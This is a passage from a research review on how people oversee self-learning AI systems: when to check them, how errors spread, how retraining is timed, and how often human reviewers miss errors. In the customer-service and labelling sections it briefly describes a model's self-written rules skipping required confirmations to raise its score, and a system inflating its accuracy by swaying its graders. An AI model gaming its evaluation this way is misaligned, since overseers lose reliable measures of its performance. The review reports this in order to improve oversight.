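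The quantity rule also shows why reading a rule can reveal a fault that testing misses. RuleChef tests its rules on held-out text. The quantity rule found only two items there, both correct, so its precision was 100%. It wrongly matched case numbers in other text, and a person could recognize that fault by reading the pattern.

### Two experts who approved different rules

In *What Should an LLM Know?*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) had nine specialists review a language model's rules about choosing good settings for software and other systems. The specialists covered eight datasets between them. For each dataset, the model proposed up to ten claims about how the settings affected results. The specialist marked each claim as valid, invalid, in need of changes or uncertain, then answered follow-up questions by email.

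The specialists accepted 47 of the 61 claims unchanged, revised eight, rejected one and were unsure about five. In the rejected claim, the model recommended that users of PostgreSQL, a database program, keep one protection against damaged data on while a more basic one was off. The specialist replied that this made no sense.

The researchers then fixed the rules and used them in 20 trials per specialist. Each trial could test 24 combinations of settings. The model proposed four of them, and an ordinary search program chose most of the others.

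Two specialists reviewed the same claims about a simulation of software planning. Each accepted six. One also revised two, which left eight rules, while the other was unsure about two, which left six. With either set of rules, the model's median distance from the ideal was 0.124, compared with 0.165 without reviewed rules.

The equal results suggest that experts can disagree about some rules without affecting the outcome. However, the two sets had much in common, and the search program had 16 more attempts to improve on a poor start. The comparison also covers only one dataset and two people.

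The method with reviewed rules was among the statistically best on seven of the eight datasets, but so was a simple search program that used neither a language model nor an expert. The reviewed rules may have helped a little, since the method had a better median than the program on seven datasets and tied with it on the eighth.

It is also unclear how much of any benefit came from the review, because Srinivasan and Menzies did not run the same method with the 61 original claims. The specialists left more than three quarters of those claims unchanged, so the unreviewed set might have worked almost as well.

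### Updates that break answers unnoticed

Approving a rule because it fixes one problem is risky, as Yu and colleagues' accumulating checks suggest. In *SKILLLENS*, Yan, Lian and colleagues (2026) observed how people make this decision. Twenty people with relevant experience had up to 40 minutes to revise a web-search skill, run the new version and decide whether to keep it. Half used ordinary tables, logs and a chat program, and the others used SkillLens, which links each change to the cases that improved or got worse.

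Several people using the ordinary tools kept a revision because it fixed the case that prompted it, even though a larger group of errors remained. People using SkillLens checked other cases before deciding. Nine of the ten people in each group finished the task, and the study doesn't show that either group produced better skills.

An overall score can hide the same problem. In *TimeEvo*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about data recorded over time, such as whether a series of measurements contains an anomaly. They had the agent review and revise its own answers once. It changed 147 answers: 49 from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong, and 42 from one wrong answer to another. Yet its average score fell by less than one point.

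Tools chosen by experts also had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues gave the agent 21 analysis tools that experts had selected for another system. The tools slightly raised the average score with each of three language models, but accuracy on the anomaly questions fell by 6 to 9 points with all three, even though one tool was designed to detect anomalies. Experts can judge that a tool is sound without knowing how a particular model will use it.

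### Testing a change before the agent adopts it

TimeEvo's answer is to compare the agent with and without a change on the same questions. The system writes new tools in response to its failures and then tests them together on questions with known answers. If the tools fix $h$ answers and break $m$ out of $n$, they pass when

$$\frac{h-m}{n} - 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{h+m}}{n} > 0.$$

The second term allows for chance. A tool that fixes three answers and breaks none fails the test, because 3 is less than 1.96 × √3, or 3.4. A tool that fixes 20 and breaks eight passes, because its net gain of 12 is more than 1.96 × √28, or 10.4. The test therefore allows some harm if the benefit is clearly larger. A looser rule also admits tools with a net gain of at least three answers, or 2% of the questions if that is more, as long as they break no more than 10% of all answers.

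With this test, the agent improved on all ten sets of questions with all three models, by an average of 7 to 9 points. In one run without the test, the agent adopted tools that left it 1.25 points worse than when it started, while the full system gained 16.25. But one set of tools that passed the test lowered accuracy on new questions by 1.3 points, and one that failed would have raised it by 5.

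TimeEvo also limits damage by having the agent answer each question before it consults a new tool. The agent keeps that answer unless the tool's evidence gives it a reason to change. When the researchers let the tools' answers replace the original ones automatically, the agent fixed more mistakes but also made far more correct answers wrong, 59 instead of 19 in one comparison.

RuleChef also benefited from a test of this kind. When its model repeatedly revised the rules without one, F1 for dates, codes and quantities fell from 74.2 to 63.2, although it rose for names and other types. When the system accepted only revisions that did well on text set aside for testing, F1 for dates, codes and quantities reached 83.5.

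*Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) combined several tests of the rules that a small customer-service model wrote for itself. A program first blocked rules with obvious faults, such as including a customer's identifying details. The model then looked for situations in which following a new rule would break company policy. These two steps let through 180 of 220 proposed changes.

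Next, the researchers ran the agent with and without each group of changes, six times per task. The tasks included some the agent had failed and others it had always completed. They kept a group if it brought at least four more successes overall, and 27 of 60 groups qualified. Their simulations suggest that 31% of groups with no effect would also qualify, so useless rules can still accumulate.

A group of rules can improve results overall even if one of them is bad. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for tasks on which the agent's success rate had fallen sharply and checked which rules it had cited when it failed. They removed five rules this way, including one that applied a procedure for basic-economy airline tickets to other cabins.

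Automatic tests miss faults that their scoring doesn't measure. In the customer-service tasks, the score depended on the final state of the database and on whether the agent gave the customer the required information. A rule to skip a confirmation required by company policy could therefore raise the score. The model's search for policy violations was meant to catch such rules, but the model had also written them and might overlook the same violation again. A person who knows the policy could spot the violation by reading the rule.

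The tests also need correct answers from outside the agent. Zhang and colleagues could generate tasks and answers from a written policy and a database, and TimeEvo used published questions. When no existing rule covers an invoice, someone has to decide the right answer before a program can test for it. People are therefore suited to judging whether a rule makes sense, and a program can help by showing them every known case the rule would change.

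Wang and colleagues found that storing rules may not be worthwhile even when screening them helps. On the shopping tasks, they had a stronger language model assess each rule before the agent stored it. This raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%. But when they gave the screened rules to the agent that normally used temporary ones, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

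### The missing long-run test

None of these studies had people review an agent's rules over many rounds. The ten-round experiment had no human reviewers, and the reviewer in Xiong and colleagues' longer runs was a program that already had the answers. RuleChef received human feedback once. The specialists in Srinivasan and Menzies' study reviewed rules that did not change afterwards, so approved rules could not influence new ones.

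It is therefore unknown whether human approval keeps errors from returning. Reviewers might reject most faulty rules and stop the cycle, but they might also approve plausible new versions of a rule they had deleted, especially if the agent's records seemed to support those versions. To find out, researchers could give several copies of an agent the same wrong rule, delete it after a few rounds, and have people review new rules in only some of the copies. They could then compare how well the reviewed and unreviewed copies did on new tasks and how often the error returned.

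Systems already in use could also provide some evidence. Agent Gym records who approved each rule and which cases prompted it. It does not yet track how often each rule applies or whether the rule's corrections turn out to be right.

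## How often to check, and what to check first

Almost none of the experiments described so far varied the time between human checks while keeping everything else the same. Simple models can still show that the best review interval depends mainly on whether the system's errors cause more errors, as in semantic drift, or build up because the world is changing, as in concept drift.

### When errors lead to more errors

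The numbers in this illustrative model do not come from a real system. In each learning cycle, the system makes $m$ new errors, and the number of errors it already has grows by a fraction $g$ because they lead to others. Every $T$ cycles, people check the system and remove a share $d$ of its errors, called the catch rate.

Suppose the system holds $E$ errors just before a check. The check leaves $(1-d)E$ of them, and these grow to $(1-d)(1+g)^T E$ by the next check. The fresh errors made in the meantime, together with the errors they have led to, add

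$$m + m(1+g) + \dots + m(1+g)^{T-1} = \frac{m\left((1+g)^T - 1\right)}{g}.$$

If the number of errors settles into a steady pattern, it reaches the same peak before every check:

$$E = \frac{m\left((1+g)^T - 1\right)/g}{1 - (1-d)(1+g)^T}.$$

A steady pattern is possible only if

$$(1-d)(1+g)^T < 1,$$

which means that the errors that survive one check must not grow back to their old number before the next. The table shows the peak for 100 fresh errors per cycle.

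| Cycles between checks | 10% growth, 80% caught | 10% growth, 50% caught | No growth, 80% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 220 | 125 |
| 5 | 900 | 3,100 | 625 |
| 7 | 1,600 | 37,000 | 875 |
| 10 | 3,300 | no limit | 1,250 |
| 16 | 44,000 | no limit | 2,000 |
| 17 | no limit | no limit | 2,125 |

If errors do not spread, doubling the interval between checks from five cycles to ten doubles the peak number of errors. If errors grow by 10% per cycle, the same change raises the peak almost fourfold. At that growth rate, errors increase without limit when checks are 17 cycles apart, even if people remove 80% of them at every check. If people remove only 50%, the longest interval that keeps errors from growing without limit is seven cycles.

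Growth rates for real systems are hard to find, but NELL's first 66 cycles allow a rough estimate. Samples from that period imply about 8,900 wrong beliefs after 22 cycles, 31,500 after 44 and 64,200 after 66. If inherited errors caused all of this acceleration, the model fits these figures with growth of 3% to 4% per cycle. At that rate, checks every ten cycles, which NELL later received, would have kept errors within a limit if each check had removed about a third of them.

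That average hides large differences between categories. Wrong entries in the card games category rose from roughly 800 to 3,300 over the last 22 cycles, or about 7% per cycle. At that rate, a check every ten cycles would have had to remove almost half of them to keep the number from growing. Reviewers can therefore save time by checking stable categories less often than fast-growing ones.

The model also assumes that people remove the same share of errors however many there are. A team with a fixed amount of time may be able to remove only a fixed number. Suppose that errors grow by 10% per cycle and the team can remove up to 2,000 at each ten-cycle check. After the first ten cycles there are about 1,600 errors, and the team can remove them all. If the team misses that check, there are about 5,700 errors by the next one. Removing 2,000 leaves 3,700. Ten cycles later, growth and new errors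 bring the total to about 11,300, and the team never catches up.

With a catch rate of 80%, the same missed check would do no lasting harm, because the peak would fall back towards 3,300 over the following checks. Rollback is closer to this case than correcting entries one by one, because deleting 2,000 recent entries takes little longer than deleting 200.

In practice, growth slows as a category runs out of similar words, but by then the category may contain little except errors.

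### When the world changes steadily

In the simplest case of concept drift, the loss from outdated conclusions rises by a fixed amount $a$ each cycle until a check restores full accuracy. If a check costs $C$ in the same units, the average cost per cycle is

$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}.$$

The first term is the cost of checking, spread over the interval. The second is the average loss, which is half the loss reached at the end of the interval. The total is lowest at

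$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{a}}.$$

If a check costs 900 and the loss rises by 2 per cycle, the best interval is 30 cycles. Manufacturers have long used the same square-root formula to decide how many parts to make in one batch. Because of the square root, a check that costs four times as much should happen half as often.

The exact interval matters little here. At 30 cycles, the average cost is 60 per cycle. At 20 or 45 cycles it is 65, and at 15 or 60 it is 75. Misjudging the best interval by a factor of two raises the average cost by only 25%. But when errors lead to more errors, checking slightly too late can raise the cost far more, as the difference between 16 and 17 cycles shows. If developers do not know how fast errors spread in a system that trains on its own conclusions, they should begin with frequent checks.

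### Fixed schedules and triggered checks

Checking on a fixed schedule takes effort even when nothing has gone wrong. The alternative is to wait until measured accuracy falls. Researchers have compared the two approaches mainly for retraining, which, like a human check, takes resources and restores some accuracy.

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared three ways of deciding when to retrain a simple classifier. Each was tested on streams of 10,000 artificial examples in which the correct answers began to change halfway through, and the classifier could retrain 5, 10 or 20 times per stream. The first version retrained at regular intervals. The second retrained whenever its error rate over the last 200 predictions passed a limit. The third retrained when ADWIN, a statistical test that compares older errors with newer ones, found a difference too large to be chance. The table shows average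 accuracy after the change began.

| When the classifier retrained | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At regular intervals | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors passed a limit | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN signalled a change | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The regular schedule did clearly better than the triggers when the change was sudden or gradual. It also did better on two real datasets, on network intrusions and loan defaults. The triggers did slightly better when the correct answers switched back and forth every 1,000 examples, probably because they reacted soon after each switch, but that difference could be due to chance.

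The error limit failed because it used between 66% and 77% of its retraining budget before anything had changed. Dasari had set the limit at 27%, when the usual error rate was about 24%. In a window of only 200 predictions, chance alone would push the error rate past that limit more than 10% of the time. ADWIN used too little of its budget under gradual change, only 30%, because errors rose too slowly to produce a sharp contrast between old and new errors.

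When each retraining took 520 steps and no other could start in the meantime, the error-limit version's accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49% to 72%, about as high as the schedule's. The delay stopped it from using its whole budget on false alarms, so a minimum wait between triggered checks might fix much of the problem. The same delay hurt the schedule with the largest budget, which called for a retraining every 500 steps and so had to skip every second one. People who need three weeks to finish a fortnightly check would also have to skip every second one.

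The timing of the change suited regular schedules, because the change always began halfway through the experiment, when a schedule had about half its budget left. The classifier was also very simple. When Dasari let it learn from the true answer after every prediction, neither the schedule nor the triggers made a practical difference, but people who can label only a few items can't supply all those answers.

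A detected change does not always justify the cost of a check. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) proposes weighing the cost of keeping an old model against the cost of replacing it. In its example, if the price of studio flats has changed but users ask mostly about mansions, retraining will not improve the answers enough to justify the expense.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, went further by forecasting the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. To do this, their program learns from a handful of earlier models how quickly accuracy declines with age. It then chooses the option with the lower cost on a cautious estimate.

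They expressed the price of retraining as a ratio, $\alpha$. A value of 0.1 means that one retraining costs as much as getting 10% of a period's predictions wrong. The researchers tested the program on data about whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall:

- At $\alpha = 0.1$, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average and reached 83% accuracy. The forecasting program retrained 2.5 times and reached 75%. ADWIN, at the stricter of two settings, retrained once and reached 70%.
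- At $\alpha = 0.9$, the best schedule never retrained, and the forecasting program almost never did. ADWIN still retrained once, because it takes no account of cost.

Across a range of costs, the forecasting program had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, though some margins were tiny. On the seventh, which covered flight delays, an earlier cost-aware method did slightly better.

Regol and colleagues also derived a limit on how many retrainings can be worthwhile. Let $L$ be the most that one additional period of newer training data can change the error rate. Over $n$ periods, the best number of retrainings is at most

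$$n - \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{L}}.$$

With ten periods and an $L$ of 0.01, the limit is six retrainings if $\alpha$ is 0.1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the limit is below one, so retraining is never worthwhile. Developers can make this calculation before they build a trigger.

A program can also learn by trial and error when to retrain a model, but the result depends on what its developers reward. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, trained a program to decide when to update a predictor of flight delays. The program made about nine updates per run, and the predictor had a higher F1 than it did under a schedule that updated it six times as often. When they rewarded gains in accuracy instead of F1, the program made about 169 updates and F1 fell. The predictor was barely better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the benefit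 of better-timed updates.

Most of these triggers require correct answers, which a system with only occasional human checks lacks. Someone would have to label a sample every cycle to decide whether a full check was due, and small samples are unreliable. Suppose a person labels 50 random conclusions per cycle and orders a full check when fewer than 85% are correct. If the system's accuracy stays at 90%, the sample will cause a false alarm in about one cycle in eight.

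Dasari suggested combining a minimum schedule with extra checks after a detected decline, but did not test the combination. This approach makes most sense for systems that train on their own conclusions. The schedule keeps the interval between checks below the point at which errors grow without limit, even if no one notices a decline, and the extra checks can only shorten that interval.

### Choosing what to check

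Once a check begins, reviewers rarely have time to look at everything. A useful way to rank the candidates is by the number of errors that a minute of checking can be expected to remove or prevent:

$$\frac{p \times k}{t},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the item is wrong, $k$ is the number of errors that correcting it would remove or prevent, and $t$ is the time it takes to check.

Suppose an entry has a 50% chance of being wrong, no other entries depend on it, and it takes five seconds to check. Checking entries like this removes six errors a minute on average. A phrase that the system uses to find new entries has a 10% chance of being bad and takes a minute to judge, but 300 entries depend on it. Checking phrases like this removes 30 errors a minute on average, so a reviewer should check the phrase first, even though it is probably fine.

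The value of $k$ also depends on timing. If errors grow by 10% per cycle, removing one now instead of ten cycles later prevents about 1.6 further errors. A recent mistake in a fast-growing category can therefore matter more than an old one that nothing depends on.

Most systems estimate only $p$, usually from their own confidence. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes a common arrangement in which the program handles cases where its confidence is high and passes the rest to a person. In the malware experiments, choosing uncertain items for labelling generally worked better than choosing at random. But a program that picks its own training examples may choose outliers, or many items that provide the same information. The paper also describes an alternative in which people choose items from a plot that places similar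 ones close together, so they can see an odd cluster whose items would be spread throughout a ranked list.

Disagreement between classifiers is another sign of error. It exposes the most errors when the classifiers rarely make the same mistakes, as Carlson and colleagues intended for NELL's components. Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10% of 1,000 words. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 180 words and both be wrong on about 10. A reviewer who settled every disagreement would miss only those 10. If the classifiers shared half their errors, they would disagree on only 100 words, and the reviewer would miss the 50 that both got wrong.

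Reviewers should check rules and phrases first when $k$ is large, as it was for NELL's rule that every university is a basketball team. To rank them by $k$, a system must record which rule produced each conclusion.

### Labelling a pattern instead of an item

*Active Learning by Labeling Features* (Druck, Settles and McCallum, 2009) tested whether people can teach a program faster by labelling patterns. One program divided advertisements for flats into parts such as rent, contact details and utilities. People usually train such a program by labelling every word in an advertisement. In the new method, the program selected single words or simple patterns for a person to label, and the person might answer that "call" usually indicates contact details.

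Labelling 22 whole advertisements, which contained 2,540 words and other symbols, gave an average accuracy of 66.1%. In one session with patterns, a first round of ten labels raised accuracy from 46.5% to 60.5%, and a second round of about the same size raised it to 67.1%. The program had already learned something before those two rounds, so the comparison is not exact. But Druck and colleagues also found that labelling patterns worked better than labelling whole advertisements for the same effort, both in experiments with real users and in simulations based on how long real users took.

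One label can have a large effect because the program applies it to every advertisement that contains the word, including unlabelled ones. The program also learns about related words, so if "call" is labelled as part of the contact details and tends to appear near telephone numbers, it can infer that telephone numbers belong there too.

The program has to choose which patterns to ask about. If it adds up its uncertainty wherever a word occurs, it favours common words. If it averages the uncertainty, it favours rare ones. One of the compromises that Druck and colleagues proposed multiplies the average uncertainty by the logarithm of the word's frequency:

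$$\log(C) \times \frac{U}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of times the word occurs and $U$ is the total uncertainty at those places. A word that occurs 1,000 times with an average uncertainty of 0.3 scores 2.1. A word that occurs five times with an average uncertainty of 0.6 scores 1.0, so the program asks about the common word first.

People could also skip a question, since many words don't indicate any particular category. The method suits categories that can be recognized by certain words. It would have worked less well for NELL's sports positions, because no single label would have been right for the ending "layer".

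### Finding errors the system is sure about

Having people check only the items a system is uncertain about has a serious weakness, because they never see the errors it made with high confidence. Andersen and Maalej acknowledge that such a system cannot detect all of its own misbehaviour.

Suppose a system has reached 10,000 conclusions. It is unsure about 1,000, of which 40% are wrong, and sure about 9,000, of which 5% are wrong. Reviewers who check every uncertain conclusion find 400 errors but miss the 450 among the confident ones, however often they repeat the check. If those missed errors lead to others, no review interval is short enough to keep the number of errors within a limit.

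Confidence scores are least reliable when inputs change. Abbassi and colleagues therefore filtered out unfamiliar images, for which even well-adjusted scores can be too high. But such a filter cannot catch an error that looks familiar. NELL, for example, classified "persistent cookies" as a baked good because the phrase closely resembled the real baked goods it had already learned.

A random sample can include these errors because the selection does not depend on what the system believes. In the example, a random sample of 200 confident conclusions would include about ten errors. Removing them makes little difference, but the sample shows that about 5% of the confident conclusions are wrong, give or take three percentage points. If the sample contained no errors, the true rate would probably be below 1.5%.

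The random sample is also necessary for measuring accuracy. Among the uncertain conclusions, only 60% are correct, so reviewers who saw nothing else would think the system much worse than it is. The two groups have to count in proportion to their size:

$$0.1 \times 0.60 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.915.$$

A sample of the whole system can still miss a fault in one part of it. The samples that revealed NELL's decline contained 100 beliefs each, but NELL had 178 categories and relations, so most categories and relations contributed one belief or none. To find the faulty ones, reviewers need to check a few random beliefs from each, and more from those growing fastest.

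When confident errors are rare, people can also look for them deliberately. Andersen and Maalej describe a design called "Trick the Model", in which people alter text or images until the system gives a confident wrong answer, then add training examples to correct the error. This can reveal faults that a small random sample would miss, but it does not show how common they are, because people have searched for the worst cases.

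### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Labelling a random sample every cycle takes time, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy without labels. The method that Platanios developed uses the rates at which classifiers agree. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates of two classifiers that answer yes or no. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

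$$a_{12} = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1 e_2.$$

This can be rearranged as

$$2a_{12} - 1 = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2).$$

Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, which has many solutions. Three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns. If each is right more often than chance, the solution for the first is

$$1 - 2e_1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

Suppose the first and second classifiers agree on 74% of words, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The right-hand side is then $\sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, so the first classifier's error rate is 10%. The same calculation gives 20% for the second and 30% for the third, and none of these estimates requires labelled words.

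NELL's classifiers did not make fully independent errors, so Platanios and colleagues assumed only that independent errors were more probable than shared ones. For 15 of NELL's categories, the resulting accuracy estimates differed from the true accuracies by less than one percentage point on average. NELL's developers had not yet built the method into NELL when they reported this result.

The simple formula fails badly when classifiers share errors. Suppose three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time, and the first two make the same mistakes. Those two agree with each other on every word, and each agrees with the third on 68%. The formula then estimates error rates of 0% for the first two and 32% for the third. A developer who trusted these figures would conclude that the only independent classifier was the worst of the three. If the first two shared half their mistakes, the estimates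 would be 11% for each and 27% for the third.

*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) makes a more basic criticism. It accepts the general agreement equations but argues that using them for independent classifiers is logically inconsistent. It also points out that an agreement rate discards information by reducing all the combinations of votes to one number. For instance, the rate doesn't show whether two classifiers agreed by both voting yes or both voting no.

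The formula can underestimate how often two classifiers are both wrong if members of a category are harder to recognize than non-members. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong about 30% of cities and 5% of other words, and half the words are cities. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they will both be wrong on 4.6% of all words, compared with the 3.1% that the formula gives.

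In 2017, Platanios and colleagues added logical constraints between categories, and their method outperformed the earlier ones. For example, a word that names a city must also name a location, so a classifier that labels "denial" a city conflicts with one that labels it not a location. Checking for such conflicts can reveal errors that comparing classifiers within a single category can miss, but not when the classifiers for both categories make matching mistakes.

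Developers can check whether their classifiers share errors by having a person label a random sample. If two classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about eight of 200 random words. Finding 20 such words would be a strong sign that the classifiers' agreement rate overstates their accuracy.

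## What human checking costs and how often reviewers are wrong

A review schedule works only if people can finish each check on time and usually judge correctly. Both become harder as a system grows and improves. In experiments, reviewers have missed from a fifth to more than two-thirds of the machine errors they were shown, depending on the kind of error.

### Where the time goes

A reviewer has to find items worth checking, understand their context, decide whether they are right, enter any corrections, and check what else those corrections change. The work each step takes grows at a different rate.

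Choosing which items to check takes people almost no time if a program does it, but a person who searches for errors by reading takes longer as the output grows. Reviewers also have to learn, once per category, what the system means by a term like "pest" or "emotion" before they can judge any entry. The time they spend judging depends on how many items they check, and the time they spend entering corrections depends on how many errors they find. Deleting a single fact usually changes little else, but editing a rule can alter every conclusion drawn from it, so the work of checking side effects depends mainly on how many rules people change and how widely those rules apply.

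Suppose a system has 200 categories with 1,000 entries each, and 10% of the entries are wrong. A reviewer needs two minutes to learn what a category covers, 10 seconds to judge an entry and 30 seconds to correct a wrong one. The table compares reading every entry with reading 20 random entries per category.

| | Reading everything | Sampling 20 per category |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 729 hours | 21 hours |
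| Twice as many entries in each category | 1,451 hours | 21 hours |
| Twice as many categories | 1,458 hours | 42 hours |
| Twice the error rate | 896 hours | 24 hours |

Checking the sample takes the same amount of work however large the categories become, but it finds only about 400 of the 20,000 errors. Its main use is to show which categories need a rollback or a better rule. It can also miss a problem, since a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing no errors when 5% of the category's entries are wrong.

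NELL's reviewers allotted their time by category, so a full pass grew from about 15 hours to 41 as the developers added categories and relations. In PEIRS, the time spent writing rules depended on the error rate, but someone still had to read the reports. Andersen and Maalej warn that a system does not scale to large workloads if a person makes every decision with a machine's advice.

### Wrong suggestions that people accept

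Adding a person does not always improve a machine's decisions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

One reason reviewers are wrong is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable.

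Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people catch different kinds of error. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Each person checked ten tables. Only the last seven counted toward the scores, and four of those had a wrong figure.

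People caught 82% of mistyped figures, such as those with two digits swapped, and 77% of figures copied from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction about electricity use, and only 21% accepted it. Reviewers of a self-training system face the same difficulty when an entry such as "chicken" looks plausible but the problem lies in how the system will use it.

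A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no measurable difference. People who distrusted AI caught more errors than people who liked it. When participants had to type in the right value after rejecting a figure, they rejected fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, and their overall accuracy was no lower. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another enter the corrections, so that the extra work does not influence the judgement.

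Experts also miss errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, and some of the assessments contained planted mistakes. They objected to 44% of the mistakes and to 10% of the correct assessments. In the robot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, 30% of takeovers by experienced operators left the robot further from its goal.

Showing reviewers a model's suggestions can also inflate the model's measured accuracy. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Those who saw labels suggested by a language model worked no faster, but they felt more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. The model scored higher when the researchers used these labels as the correct answers than when they used labels from people who had seen no suggestions.

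These excerpts often had several reasonable labels, so the change does not prove that people became less accurate. But it means that a system can raise its score by influencing the people who grade it. Anyone measuring a learner's accuracy should therefore use labels from reviewers who have not seen its answers.

### When the remaining errors are rare

More than half of the scored figures in the greenhouse gas experiment were wrong. A reviewer of a good system may encounter only one error in every hundred items, and people are worse at finding things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had participants look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Looking for a tool is simpler than judging a fact, so the size of the effect may differ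 when reviewers check facts.

Even if reviewers stay equally alert, rare errors change the value of their objections. Take the rates from *EduPanel*, and suppose that reviewers check 1,000 yes-or-no conclusions and reverse every one they object to:

- If 200 conclusions are wrong, they fix 88 and spoil 80 correct ones, a small improvement.
- If ten are wrong, they fix about four and spoil 99, so accuracy falls from 99% to about 90%.

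With these rates, reversing rejected answers does more harm than good once fewer than about 18.5% of the conclusions are wrong, so an equally careful reviewer can improve a poor system but damage a good one. Deleting the rejected conclusions instead would avoid adding false ones, but it would still remove 99 correct ones.

Reviewers also have good reason to spend less time on a better system. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who checks drafts, each with a probability $q$ of containing an error. If there is an error, the average time needed to find it is $\kappa$ minutes. Repairing it costs $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $c$ minutes later. The checking time that minimises the total cost is

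$$V = \kappa \ln\left(\frac{q}{q^{\dagger}}\right), \qquad q^{\dagger} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R},$$

where $q^{\dagger}$ is the error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. With five minutes to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 lost if it gets through, $q^{\dagger}$ is 0.85%. The table applies the formula to better and better systems.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts released with an error |
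|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% |

Until the system is good enough to go unchecked, improving it saves reviewers time but does not reduce the errors that get through. The exact result depends on how quickly people are assumed to find errors, but any reviewer who expects fewer errors has a reason to check less.

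The falling catch rate is dangerous for a system that trains on its own conclusions, because errors can spread faster than reviewers remove them. The cost $c$ of a missed error should then include the later errors it will cause. If including them makes $c$ ten times as high, the best checking time at a 1% error rate rises from under a minute to about 12 minutes, and the reviewer catches 92% of errors instead of 15%.

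Stopping checks altogether requires a lot of evidence. In Lijo's example, people would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. An autonomous learner may change before they finish, in which case the early drafts would be weak evidence of how its current version performs.

Long sessions cause further misses. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, and did not recover afterwards. The greenhouse gas task took only about nine minutes. Participants spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the others, but they may have sped up as much from practice as from fading attention.

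### Checking the reviewers

A developer can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting known errors. Suppose the developer hides 50 among a system's conclusions, and the reviewer finds 30 of them along with 120 real errors. If the two kinds are equally hard to spot, the reviewer catches about 60% of errors, and about 80 real ones remain. With only 50 planted errors, the 60% is a rough figure, with a margin of error of 14 points. Spreading the planted errors through a session also lets the developer see whether the reviewer tires. Adding them makes errors less rare in the material under review.

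Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble the real ones. The workers in the greenhouse gas experiment would look far more reliable on a test full of swapped digits than they were on figures that broke the counting rules. Developers also have to remove every planted error before the system retrains, or it will learn from them.

A second reviewer who has not seen the first one's decisions can find some of the errors the first missed. Suppose half of a system's errors are as easy to spot as the misspelled figures and half are as hard as the rule violations. One reviewer would catch 56.5% of all the errors. Two would catch about 75%, and almost all the errors they missed would be of the hard kind. If every error were equally hard to spot, two would catch 81%. Two people who lack the same knowledge will often make the same mistake, so a specialist in the counting rules would be a better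 second reviewer than another online worker.

Developers must also decide what to do when two reviewers disagree. If reviewers err at the rates reported in *EduPanel* and judge independently, rejecting a conclusion when either reviewer objects catches 69% of errors but also rejects 19% of correct conclusions. Rejecting only when both object reduces false rejections to 1%, but catches only 19% of errors.

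Discussion can settle some disagreements. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers scored research proposals alone, discussed their differences in pairs and then revised their scores. Their agreement with researchers from another pair was 53% before the discussions and 68% for scores given afterwards with strong confidence. Some of the original disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, which is easy to correct. The gain reflects both discussion and the removal of less confident scores, and agreement does not show that the scores are correct.

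### Hiding the answer and showing the source

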